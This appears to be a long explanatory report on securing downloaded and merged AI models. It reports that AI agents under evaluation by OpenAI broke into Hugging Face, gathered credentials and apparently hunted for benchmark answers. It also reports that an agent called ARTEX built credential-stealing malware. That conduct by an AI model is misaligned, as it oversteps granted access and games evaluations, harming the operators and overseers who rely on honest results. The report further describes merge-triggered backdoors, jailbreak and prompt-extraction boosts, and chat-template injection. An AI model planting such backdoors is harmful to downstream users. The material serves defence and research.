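Amplification can make a malicious model easier to detect by increasing its distance from the base model. At strong settings, the malicious model was 80 to 158 away from the base, while an honest fully fine-tuned model was 62 away. Yin and colleagues point out that a simple limit on distance might catch the malicious one. At moderate settings, it was 35 to 57 away, closer to the base than the honest model. But their own unamplified adapters were only 4 to 9 away, so a developer who compared it with other adapters rather than full fine-tunes might still find a distance of 35 suspicious.

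The main LoBAM experiments reported attack success but not accuracy on ordinary images. The omission matters because amplifying part of the change fine-tuning makes to a model can also damage the model, and a damaged model is easy to reject.

### Language models and the utility check

Yuan and colleagues measured both sides when they compared attacks on language models. They used Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and merged models for three tasks: judging whether two sentences mean the same thing (the MRPC test), judging whether a passage answers a question, and detecting hate speech in tweets. The attacker supplied the MRPC model. The table shows the MRPC results before and after merging by task arithmetic.

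| Model supplied | Attack success before merging | Attack success after merging | Accuracy before merging | Accuracy after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | – | 80.8% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 100% | 0% | 77.2% | 68.2% |
| BadMerging, adapted | 0% | 0% | 54.6% | 67.0% |
| LoBAM, weaker setting | 100% | 0.4% | 6.0% | 54.6% |
| LoBAM, stronger setting | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 50.6% |
| Merge Hijacking | 100% | 100% | 80.8% | 74.4% |

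Yuan and colleagues designed an attack called Merge Hijacking. Its success rate after merging ranged from 91.8% to 100% across all three tasks and four merging methods.

LoBAM at its stronger setting also reached 100%, but the model got none of its own task's questions right, probably because it no longer gave either of the two permitted answers. Even after it was merged with two benign models, its accuracy was about the same as guessing. A developer who tested the download on a few dozen ordinary questions would have rejected it before merging.

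The same check would have passed the Merge Hijacking model, which scored exactly as well on its own task as a clean model. After merging, the backdoor lowered the score by 3.4 percentage points on MRPC and by at most 1 point on the other two tasks. The developer would see only the 74.4% score and would have no clean merge to compare it with. With 500 test questions, that score also has a standard error of about 2 points.

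Utility checks therefore remove poorly made malicious models from a developer's shortlist but leave the well-made ones on it. They are still worth running, because they take little effort and force an attacker to do more work.

LoBAM reduced the uploaded model's accuracy less on other models. On Qwen-7B, the attack at the weaker setting still succeeded 75.6% of the time after merging, and the uploaded model scored 69.2% on its own task, against about 86% for a clean one. A developer comparing several candidates would probably reject it, but one who had no alternative might accept it.

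The 0% for BadMerging in the table is weak evidence of how dangerous it is to language models. Yuan and colleagues left out trigger optimisation, which is half of the original design, and the adapted backdoor did not work even before merging.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the malicious model's share of the merge, which would be about 0.33 if all three models were weighted equally. At 0.2, the backdoor could still succeed often. At much lower shares it failed, but the merged model also lost most of the skill that the developer wanted from the malicious model, and its performance on MRPC approached guessing. At shares above 0.33, the merged model was less accurate on the other two tasks.

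### From fixed answers to open-ended text

The backdoor in these experiments produces one fixed word, which is much easier than making a model write a convincing false report or unsafe code. Yuan and colleagues found that the backdoor succeeded less often as the fixed output became longer.

*RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that older attacks fail on text generation because a language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on the ones before it. A small change in the weights can alter an early word and so change the text that follows. A classifier chooses from a short list of answers, so the same small change often doesn't affect its answer.

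They tested this on Llama-3-8B, merging models for following instructions, mathematics, several languages and medical questions. Merge Hijacking had a 0% success rate with all four merging methods in the main comparison. LoBAM averaged 22.5% when the trigger appeared in the attacker's own kind of task and 51.9% in other kinds. Their new attack, RogueMerge, averaged 100% and 99.3% in the same two cases. As with BadMerging, the attacker prepares for an unknown merge, here by training the model to work under many simulated merges, including unfavourable ones.

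Yuan and colleagues also used Llama-3-8B, so the choice of model doesn't explain why Merge Hijacking succeeded in more than 90% of cases in one paper and never in the other. The difference between short answers and longer text is a plausible explanation. But researchers who present a new attack also adapt the older ones for comparison, and they have no strong reason to make them work well, as the adapted BadMerging illustrates. A 0% success rate in a rival's comparison therefore doesn't show that an attack is harmless.

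RogueMerge can also make a merged model generally easier to misuse, without any hidden trigger. The table shows average success across four merging methods for three kinds of misuse. The first figure in each pair is for prompts like those the attacker trained on, and the second is for unfamiliar prompts.

| Misuse of the merged model | All models clean | One RogueMerge model |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking: wording a harmful request so that the model answers it | 2% / 27% | 77.3% / 68.3% |
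| Extracting the operator's hidden instructions | 7.8% / 8% | 78% / 78.9% |
| Prompt injection: planting instructions in the text that the model processes | 29.5% / 34.6% | 48.3% / 47.3% |

The new method adds little for prompt injection because the adapted older attacks already averaged 42% to 44%. The other two increases are large, even though the jailbreaking tests included an additional model trained for safety.

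These weaknesses are easier to find than a backdoor because they affect every prompt of the relevant kind. A developer who tries some known jailbreaks on the merged model will see the same high success rate as an attacker. Zhang, He and colleagues acknowledge this but add that an attacker could hide the weakness again by tying it to a trigger.

### Models that seem harmless until somebody merges them

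Every backdoor described so far is already active in the uploaded model, so someone who knew the trigger could set it off before the merge. In more recent attacks, the trigger does not work before the merge.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, trained sets of models so that the backdoor appeared only after the developer had merged them. Triggered inputs produced the attacker's answer no more often than random guessing before merging, but the success rate reached nearly 100% afterwards. The researchers tested image models, the older language model BERT and large language models, on 12 datasets in total. Detectors found nothing wrong with the separate models, even with the most information about the attack available.

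This attack is limited because the attacker must control all the specialised models, and a developer must choose the whole set from a hub and merge it. That might happen if the models appeared under several accounts, or if one publisher offered a matching collection and suggested combining them, but it is much less likely than a developer choosing one bad model. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack on the safety training of language models, which also uses several source models that are harmless separately but produce a severely unsafe model when merged.

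By October 2026, a version of the attack needed only one malicious model. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who publishes a model presented as a safety specialist. On its own, the model refuses harmful requests, with or without the trigger. When a developer merges it with benign models that the attacker has never seen, the merged model answers harmful requests that contain the trigger.

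Every possible setting of the weights can be pictured as a point on a map, with a region in which the model refuses triggered harmful requests. Most safe models lie well inside this region. The attacker places the malicious model just inside the border, at a spot where the changes that merging usually brings will move it outside. Chen and colleagues prove that such spots exist, assuming that at least one suitable merge pushes the model outwards. The proof does not show that an arbitrary merge will do so, and the case for that rests on the experiments.

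They tested three open models with 120 harmful requests. In each case they merged the malicious model with one or two honest ones, using three merging methods. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

| Base model | Malicious model alone, with trigger | Merged model, with trigger | Merged model, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 91% to 94% | 8% to 18% |
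| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 86% to 89% | 3% to 4% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0% | 93% to 96% | 0% |

On Llama, the malicious model looked safer than the original, which failed to refuse 8% of the requests without the trigger and 10% with it. A developer choosing by safety benchmark score would have picked the malicious model.

The last column shows that a developer has some chance of noticing a problem on Llama. A merge of clean Llama models failed to refuse only 2.5% of requests without the trigger, so anyone who ran the same safety test before and after merging would see the rise to 18%. The Qwen results showed no such rise. An honest model is also unlikely to end up by accident with weights that let a hidden behaviour survive merging. When Chen and colleagues left out either of two parts of their training method on Llama, the attack's success rate after merging was at most 12.5%.

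Developers cannot rule out this attack by testing each model's behaviour before merging. With BadMerging or Merge Hijacking, a good enough search of the downloaded model could in principle find the backdoor. In this attack, the behaviour appears only after merging, so even someone who guessed the trigger and typed it into the downloaded model would get a refusal. One detector did little better than chance on the malicious models but reliably picked out triggered requests in the merged ones.

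### How closely the experiments resemble real use

The language models with known sizes in these experiments have 7 to 9 billion weights. Hobbyists and small firms merge models of that size, and Chen and colleagues note that one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has more than 160 merged derivatives on Hugging Face. The percentages may not hold for much larger models. BadMerging was weaker on the larger image model, but Yin and colleagues got 98% or more from the fully fine-tuned version with that same architecture, so the effect of size is uncertain even for image models.

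Most of the merges also used benign models that the researchers had trained themselves, under similar conditions to the malicious one. Published models vary more. When Yuan and colleagues merged a malicious Llama model with two published mathematics models, one of them from Nvidia, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 81.2% on MRPC and 76.8% on mathematical word problems, which is still high enough to be dangerous. Chen and colleagues used published fine-tunes as the benign models for Qwen-3.5-9B, and their attack succeeded more often there than on the other two base models.

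The attack's success rate also depends on the form of the trigger. Merge Hijacking reached 100% with a rare two-letter string that ordinary users would almost never type, about 87% with a whole sentence, 78% with a particular grammatical structure, and 53% to 56% with a pair of symbols. An attacker who needs a natural-looking trigger, for example because somebody reads the inputs, may have to accept a lower success rate.

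The measurements for harmful requests are rougher than those for fixed answers. In their main results, Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful based on keywords in the reply, which are a poor guide to how useful the reply would be to a criminal. A 95% success rate in that test means that the safety training had stopped working on triggered requests, not that 95% of the replies contained accurate and dangerous instructions.

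All these researchers also put the malicious model into the merge themselves, so their results measure only how often a trigger works once a developer has chosen the model. The attacker must still get the trigger into the finished system's input. This is easy with a public chatbot but harder with an internal tool that reads only a company's own documents, unless the attacker can plant the trigger in one of them.

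## Checking the publisher and the files: what a model hub verifies

Hugging Face confirms very little about who made a model or what it was made from, and its scanners can miss even malware in the files. A model's page mixes the publisher's own statements with counts and scan results that Hugging Face adds, so a reader can easily assume that Hugging Face has confirmed all of it.

### What is on a model page

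| Item | Who supplies it | What the hub checks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account name | Whoever registers it | That no other account has the name now | An imitator can register a similar name, or one that its owner gave up |
| Organisation's verified badge | The hub | That the account belongs to the organisation | Readers may take it as approval of each model |
| Model card | The publisher | Not whether the text is true | Anyone can copy a good card |
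| Claimed base model | The publisher | Not whether the weights match | A false claim places the model in a trusted family |
| Benchmark scores | Usually the publisher | Usually nothing | The publisher can invent, copy or inflate them |
| Downloads | The hub's counter | Requests for files, not people | A program can download the same model repeatedly |
| Likes | Users' accounts | That an account gave the like | One person can run many accounts |
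| Scan result | The hub and its partners | Known malware and unsafe code | A pass covers only what the scanner looks for |

A repository's full name consists of an account name and a model name, as in openai/privacy-filter. Only the account name identifies the publisher, since anyone can put "Llama" or "GPT" in a model name.

The best-known demonstration of a misleading account name is PoisonGPT, which the French company Mithril Security published in July 2023. Its researchers took GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited the weights so that the model's output named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. They uploaded the edited model under the name EleuterAI, where a hasty reader would have missed the dropped "h". On a benchmark for recognising toxic text, its accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, too little to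 reveal the false fact.

An attacker can also use a company's exact name if the company has not registered it on the hub. In a case that Prompt Risk DB lists as "organization confusion", a researcher created Hugging Face organisations in the names of real companies. Employees assumed the accounts were official and asked to join, and the researcher could then have replaced any models they uploaded. The researcher also showed that a freely available editing tool could put false facts into Llama-2-7b.

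In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, pointed out that when a publisher deletes an account, someone else can register its name. Older programs that request a model by account and model name then download the new owner's files, and there is no misspelling to notice. A developer can prevent this by requesting an exact version by its commit hash, the code the hub uses to identify that version. The download then fails because the new owner's repository doesn't contain it.

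Even a genuine account offers no protection if an attacker takes it over or breaks into the hub. Hugging Face was broken into in July 2026, although the company saw no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Cryptographic signatures are a separate check that addresses this danger.

People who merge models need to be especially careful about the claimed base model. Hugging Face places a model in a base model's family tree based on the publisher's claim, so a stranger's upload can appear among the descendants of a well-known model without any test of its weights. A copied model card is also misleading because it includes the original model's benchmark scores, and a reader who looks them up will find genuine results for a different model.

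### Downloads, likes and the fake Privacy Filter

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that the imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

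That is nearly four downloads a second for an unknown publisher, and HiddenLayer considers the figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. A visitor who opened the list of likes might have noticed this, but the total alone looked impressive.

The model card was almost identical to OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script from the repository. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public web page. On Windows, that command led to the installation of a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

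The attack did not use the weights, and the final program was never in the repository. A scan of the repository's files could have found only the short script that started the process. The attackers could also change the command on the outside page without uploading anything new for the hub to scan.

HiddenLayer found nearly the same script in six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April. The repositories' names included words common in community model names, such as "Merged", "Distilled" and "uncensored". The attackers apparently also targeted people who download other users' fine-tunes and merges.

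An older account is only slightly more reassuring than a new one. At the end of November 2026, the software security company JFrog uncovered 3,501 fake Spaces (small applications that run on Hugging Face) belonging to 175 accounts. Most of the accounts had been created the year before, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The Spaces led visitors to GitHub repositories whose owners had given each other about 340,000 stars, roughly 200 per repository. A model card's link to a popular GitHub project is therefore also easy to fake.

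An unsafe page may also stay online for a long time. The security company Aikido found 42 phishing pages among the hub's Spaces in October 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that 23 of them were more than a year old.

### Malware scans and pickle files

The hub's most general check is an antivirus scan. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file with ClamAV at each commit (each saved change to a repository) and warns visitors if a file fails. Cisco supplies an updated version of ClamAV. Antivirus programs rely heavily on signatures, which are patterns of bytes from known malware, so new or disguised malware may get through. A file with no badge has not passed the scan, which may be waiting to start, still be running, or have ended in an error.

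Pickle files need a separate check because they can run commands when a program loads them. A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and those instructions can call other functions. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, saves weights in this format by default. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub lists the functions each pickle imports. A weights file normally needs only a few functions that rebuild tables of numbers, so a function that starts other programs is a strong warning sign.

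The hub's scanner, Picklescan, checks files against a list of forbidden functions. The security company ReversingLabs points out that researchers at Checkmarx easily found dangerous functions that were not on the list. In February 2025, ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that the scanner had not flagged. Their pickle files were deliberately broken partway through. Python carries out a pickle's instructions in order, so the harmful ones ran before the break, while the scanner gave an error and missed them.

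Judging by screenshots, the two models had been online for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a new technique than a serious campaign, because they did not imitate any popular model. They could still have given an outsider control of a user's computer.

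A list of permitted functions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it blocks anything unfamiliar. PyTorch has taken this approach by default since version 2.6 through its "weights_only" setting, which loads only a small set of approved object types from a pickle.

Hugging Face also displays scan results from outside companies. Its *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog explains that JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a weights file, because such code is not always malicious. A second *Third-party scanner* page describes a tool from Protect AI that looks for attacks in pickle and several other formats. More scanners make a known attack less likely to get through, but the warnings help only people who see them. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the warning as a little tag beside the file on the website. A developer whose program downloads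 the model automatically may never visit that page.

### Safetensors and the repository's own code

Downloaders can avoid pickles by using the safetensors format. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each table of weights, and the rest of the file is numbers.

Converting a model from PyTorch format to safetensors can still be a weak point. Hugging Face has a bot that proposes safetensors versions of other people's models. HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious PyTorch model to impersonate the bot and offer altered files to any repository that trusted it, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. The safetensors format would still have worked as intended, but the files would have contained the attacker's weights.

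Safetensors also covers only the weights. A repository may include Python files that define an unusual architecture, and its configuration file can point to them. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, does not run this code unless the user sets trust_remote_code to true. The code can then do anything the user's own programs can do, and it runs before the library reads any weights.

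An attacker used this option in a campaign that JFrog reported on 24 November 2026. A new account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, supposedly a fine-tuned version of a small Llama model. Anyone who loaded it with trust_remote_code enabled would have run a program that collected passwords and access keys and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a summary of JFrog's report, says an AI agent called ARTEX built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own keys by mistake. That mistake gave JFrog much of its evidence, but nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

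The first model contained the same harmful code in two pickle files, which PyTorch 2.6 and later block by default. Five hours later, the account published mistral-7b-utterance, which had no weights, so the pickle scanners had nothing to find, and the hub displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign that the program had stolen anything from an outside victim.

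A careful downloader could have become suspicious without reading any code. Transformers already supports the Llama and Mistral architectures, so an ordinary fine-tune of either doesn't need trust_remote_code. The option is more reasonable for a new architecture, but somebody has to read the Python files before enabling it.

Leaving the option off does not protect a user who runs a script by hand, as the fake Privacy Filter's card instructed. Attackers can also exploit flaws in the software that loads a model. An article reposted on longform.social describes a flaw in Transformers that let specially made models run code, and a similar flaw in the database program ChromaDB. Checking a download therefore includes keeping this software up to date.

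### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single text a language model receives, marking which parts come from the user, the model and the operator. By altering the template, an attacker can insert instructions that the user never sees, without changing the model's weights. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) describes tests of harmful templates on 18 models and four programs for running models, and such templates passed the hub's scans.

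Criminals used altered templates in the five repositories that a project called Malspark reported on 27 November 2026. Malspark had scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face the day before. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), the five had a combined download count of 2,428 by then, which rose to 2,807 before the hub disabled them. Probably far fewer users were affected, since one person can download a model repeatedly and a download alone did no damage.

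Two of the repositories offered "uncensored" language models in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers that keeps the weights and the chat template in one file. The attacker added a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that the usual software never reads. The attacker also altered the template so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and start the program. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), chatting with the model was harmless unless the user copied and ran the command.

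The other three repositories targeted AI agents that can run commands without asking the user. When a user's message contained an ordinary phrase such as "What is", the template added false system instructions to download and run a script. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files in Malspark's tests. The safetensors format would have prevented only part of the attack. 黃 notes in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that a safetensors file has no room for an attached program, but its chat template is in a separate file that an attacker can alter just as easily.

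Faisal says the two "uncensored" models appeared on 22 and 24 November, while HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* says 14 and 16 November. Both say the attacker changed the templates on 26 November, after the upload. Anyone who read the original templates would not have found the malicious command, so a check is valid only for the version examined.

A malicious template can also exploit the program that processes it. JFrog lists only one publicly known case in which loading a GGUF file could run code this way, and it affects llama-cpp-python versions before 0.2.72. Current versions of Transformers process templates in a restricted environment, but some servers do not.

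### What the file checks stop

| Precaution | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus scan | Files that match known malware | New malware, or programs that a script downloads later |
| Pickle scan | Pickles that import functions known to be dangerous | Functions missing from the list, and files the scanner cannot read properly |
| Using only safetensors | Code that runs when the weights load | Scripts, custom Python code and altered chat templates |
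| Leaving trust_remote_code off | The repository's Python code running through Transformers | Unsafe pickles, and scripts that the user starts |
| Replacing the chat template with the base model's own | Instructions hidden in the template | Attacks in any other file |

None of these precautions examines what the weights have learned, so a model made with the BadMerging or Merge Hijacking attack would pass every check in the table if it were in safetensors format, with no scripts and an ordinary template.

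When a developer merges models, malware in a file does not enter the merged weights, and an altered chat template carries over only if the developer copies it along with the other settings. But a backdoor in the weights can pass to everyone who uses the merged model.

### Has anyone found a backdoor in the weights?

Counts of malicious uploads vary widely because they measure different things. In early 2024, JFrog found roughly 100 uploads that did something hidden when a user loaded them. Most were apparently harmless demonstrations, and JFrog called ten "truly malicious", according to an Ars Technica article reposted by l33tdawg (2024). By May 2026, Protect AI had examined more than four million models and flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). Six months later, Malspark reported five malicious uploads.

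Protect AI's total is about 10,000 times Malspark's, but it includes anything suspicious, and code in a model file often has a harmless purpose. Malspark's published scanner checks for attached programs and suspicious chat templates, so its five cases are not a count of every malicious repository. Neither figure includes backdoors in weights, because neither method checks for them.

News reports can use "backdoor" for both malicious code in a model's files and harmful behavior trained into its weights, which makes the two attacks hard to tell apart. The Next Web writes that security firms found models with hidden backdoors on Hugging Face in 2024, but these were code in the files that gave an outsider access to the user's computer. The weights of such a model may be normal.

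None of the criminal uploads described here had a backdoor in its weights. PoisonGPT did involve altered weights, but a security company made it as a demonstration, and the false answer needed no secret trigger. There is thus no confirmed criminal case among these incidents. How reassuring this is depends on how likely somebody would have been to discover one. If *p* is the probability, before looking at the evidence, that a criminal has put such a backdoor on the hub, and *r* is the chance that somebody would have found and reported it, then

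> probability that one exists, given no report = p × (1 − r) / (1 − p × r)

Suppose that *p* is 50%. The other numbers are also invented.

| Chance that somebody would have reported it | Probability that one exists, given no report |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 5% | 49% |

The last row is probably closest to the real situation. Victims of a weight-level backdoor may never notice it, because a wrong answer from a backdoored model looks like an ordinary mistake, whereas stolen passwords and strange network connections give investigators something to trace. Even someone who found the trigger would struggle to prove that the publisher planted it, since models also pick up odd behaviour from their training data by accident.

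A better reason to think that criminal weight-level backdoors are rare is that a thief who wants passwords can get them with a short script and a copied model card. A backdoor in the weights takes more skill and is useful only if somebody deploys the model in a system where the attacker can send it the trigger. It would suit an attacker who wanted to make a particular fraud filter or safety system fail. That attacker would also have more reason to avoid attention, so recorded incidents are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen.

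### An order of checks before loading a model

Hugging Face advises users to know the contributor, avoid pickle files in production, use safetensors and test models away from production systems. The following order puts the quickest checks first and leaves loading the model until last:

1. Follow a link from the publisher's own website to the repository, and compare the account name letter by letter. Ignore the trending list, downloads and likes.
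2. Look through the list of files. Choose safetensors for the weights, and be suspicious of a model card that asks for a script or for trust_remote_code when the base model needs neither.
3. Look at the scan result for every file, and treat a missing badge as an unfinished scan. If a pickle is unavoidable, use PyTorch 2.6 or later with weights_only on.
4. Compare the chat template with the one from the base model's official repository. If they differ for no clear reason, use the official one.
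5. Download one exact version and record its commit hash. Repeat the checks before accepting an update.
6. Load the model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or access keys. Do not run any command that appears in its replies, and do not connect it to an agent that can run commands by itself.

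## Checking provenance: signatures, build records and tests of ancestry

A developer who has followed those steps has one exact version of a model and no known malware in its files, but only the publisher's word for where the weights came from. Provenance, the record of who made a model, from what and how, and whether anyone has altered it since, involves three separate questions:

- Are these the files that the publisher released? A digital signature can settle this.
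- How did the publisher make them? Build records describe the process.
- Do the weights descend from the claimed base model? A lineage test compares the two models.

A good result on one provenance check is no evidence about the others. A publisher can validly sign a model whose card names the wrong base, and a model that really descends from Llama may be unsigned.

### Signing the files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a standard for signing models. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it, signing and checking come down to five steps:

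1. The publisher's program calculates a cryptographic hash of every file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same one.
2. The program writes a manifest, a list that gives each file's path and hash.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, which only the publisher holds. One signature covers the weights, configuration and other files together.
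4. The publisher ties the key to an identity, for example with a certificate from a company's own certificate system.
5. The downloader recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, checks the signature with the matching public key, and confirms that the identity is the expected one.

The downloader should also reject any file that is not on the list, since an added script would have no hash to compare.

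Publishers who do not want to manage a long-lived key can use Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. They log in with an existing account and receive a short-lived certificate. Sigstore records the signing in a public log.

A signature does little to protect a downloader who does not know whose it should be. The researchers who uploaded an altered GPT-J under the misspelled name EleuterAI could have validly signed it as EleuterAI. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the downloader to enter the expected identity and the login provider that confirms it. The downloader should get both from a source other than the model's page, such as the publisher's own website.

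Large publishers have begun to sign their models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Google's hub Kaggle as a second adopter, but calls the work there an experiment and a prototype. The Coalition for Secure AI (March 2026), another industry group, published a paper on signing that treats producers and users of models separately and describes levels of maturity. None of these sources shows that individual publishers sign their fine-tunes, and someone who downloads a hobbyist's model from Hugging Face should not expect to find a signature.

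### Pinning a download to one version

Even without a signature, a developer can make sure that a model does not change after the first check by pinning every request to the recorded commit hash. A request for a model by name alone normally returns the latest version, so a program that downloads it again next month may get different weights.

In a May 2026 advisory about malware, the security consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) told companies to compare every Hugging Face model in use with the official publisher's account before restarting their automated systems, and to pin all future downloads to a verified commit. The comparison should come first, because a developer who pins a bad version will keep getting it. A developer who uses an adapter needs to pin both the adapter and its base model.

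Even when a developer pins a version, the hub controls which files it sends. The developer can save the hash of every file at the first download, then recalculate and compare the hashes after each later download to detect changes without relying on the hub. A company can also use its own key to sign the copy it has checked, then set its servers to load only models with that signature.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

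The July 2026 breach gave developers a reason not to rely on the hub for everything. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder was a group of AI agents, and OpenAI (2026) has acknowledged that they were its own models, which it was evaluating at the time.

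Hugging Face said that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that it had verified its published software packages and container images as clean. The statement about packages and images gives stronger assurance, because it reports the result of a check rather than a lack of evidence. To confirm that all of the more than 3 million models were unaltered, the company would need a record of each that the intruder could not have reached.

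The company published a fuller reconstruction on 27 July. According to a summary of it, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents obtained write permissions and opened a stored secret that contained 136 keys. Hugging Face found no unauthorised commit or package that had shipped, but this offers little reassurance because the agents were apparently looking for benchmark answers, not trying to alter models.

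An intruder who can write to a hub's storage can replace a model's weights. If the hub also holds the list of hashes and the key for checking the signature, the intruder can replace those too, and the downloader's check will succeed. A signature protects against a breach of the hub only if the publisher keeps the private key outside the hub.

The Kaggle prototype did not fully meet this condition. The hub signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, to spare publishers extra work. The table compares that arrangement with two others.

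| What goes wrong | Developer pins the version and rechecks saved hashes | Hub signs at upload | Publisher signs with a key kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uploads a new version with the publisher's stolen password | The developer keeps getting the old version | The new version has a valid signature | The new version fails the check |
| An intruder in the hub replaces the stored weights | The hashes no longer match | The old signature fails, but an intruder who controls the hub's login system could make a new one | The replaced weights fail the check |
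| A thief steals the publisher's private key and password | The developer keeps getting the old version | The new version has a valid signature | The new version has a valid signature |
| The publisher is malicious from the start | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Saved hashes do well in the table only on the assumption that the developer's first download was genuine. Someone who first downloads the model after the attack has no saved hash to compare it with. Sigstore's public log would help in the second row, because a publisher who watched it could notice a signature they had not made.

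A signature would not have stopped the altered chat templates that Malspark reported in November 2026 either. The same account uploaded the models and changed the templates, so it could have signed the new versions too.

### Build records and whom to trust

A build attestation is a signed statement that a particular process turned certain inputs into a certain output, with a hash for each. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) lists the base model, the datasets, the software and their licences, and can also be signed. A signature on either record proves who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true.

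These records are less developed than signing. Maruseac and colleagues reserved a section of the signature file for extra information, but in June 2025 they still listed training data sources, hardware and compliance details as future additions. OpenSSF also described generating AI-BOMs as a plan in its account of the Kaggle prototype. A downloader who wants to know how a stranger made a fine-tune will often have only the model card.

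Where a record does exist, its entries deserve different amounts of trust.

| Entry | Whom the reader has to trust | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Nobody, if the files are at hand | Anyone can recalculate them |
| Base model | The publisher | A lineage test can support or undermine the claim |
| Training data | The publisher and everyone who supplied data | If the data are public, anyone can read them, but not confirm that the publisher used nothing else |
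| Training code and settings | The publisher, or the company that ran the training | Repeating the training gives a similar model, but rarely an identical one |
| Merge recipe | The person who did the merge | Anyone with the same input models can repeat the arithmetic |
| Benchmark scores | Whoever ran the benchmark | Anyone can run it again |

The merge recipe is the easiest part of a model's history to confirm. Merging by a fixed formula involves no further training, so anyone who uses the same inputs, coefficients and software should get the same weights, apart from small rounding differences. A match confirms what went into the merge, but each input model still needs its own safety check.

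Training data are much harder to check. Suppose a record lists a file of 50,000 legal questions, with its hash. The hash identifies the file exactly, but a reader has to open the file to discover that 500 of the questions contain a trigger. A publisher can also leave a second file out of the record. An omission would be harder to hide if an independent cloud company ran the training and signed the attestation, but the reader would have to trust that company. The 500 questions with the trigger would also still be in the file.

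Nobody can reliably add these records later, because attestations depend on evidence that the publisher saved during training. Most models already on a hub have no such evidence, which leaves only their weights and outputs to examine.

### Testing ancestry from a model's outputs

A model card may omit or misstate the base model without any intent to deceive. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that a publisher may leave the entry out or make a mistake, and that people also re-upload other people's models.

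Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a fine-tuned language model and its base often continue a text in the same way. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. They give both models the same random prompts and record the next token (a word or part of a word) that each considers most likely. The prompts avoid familiar phrases, which almost any model would finish in the same way. The measure is

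> agreement = prompts on which both models choose the same next token ÷ all prompts

No fixed level of agreement proves descent, because unrelated models also agree, both by chance and because they were trained on similar text. The test therefore measures the suspect model's agreement with several control models as well, which are similar to the claimed base but not ancestors of the suspect. The test confirms descent only if the suspect agrees significantly more with the base than with every control.

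Here is the test with invented results from 1,000 prompts.

| Model compared with the suspect | Agreement | z-value of the difference from the base |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed base | 52% | – |
| Control A | 41% | 4.9 |
| Control B | 38% | 6.3 |
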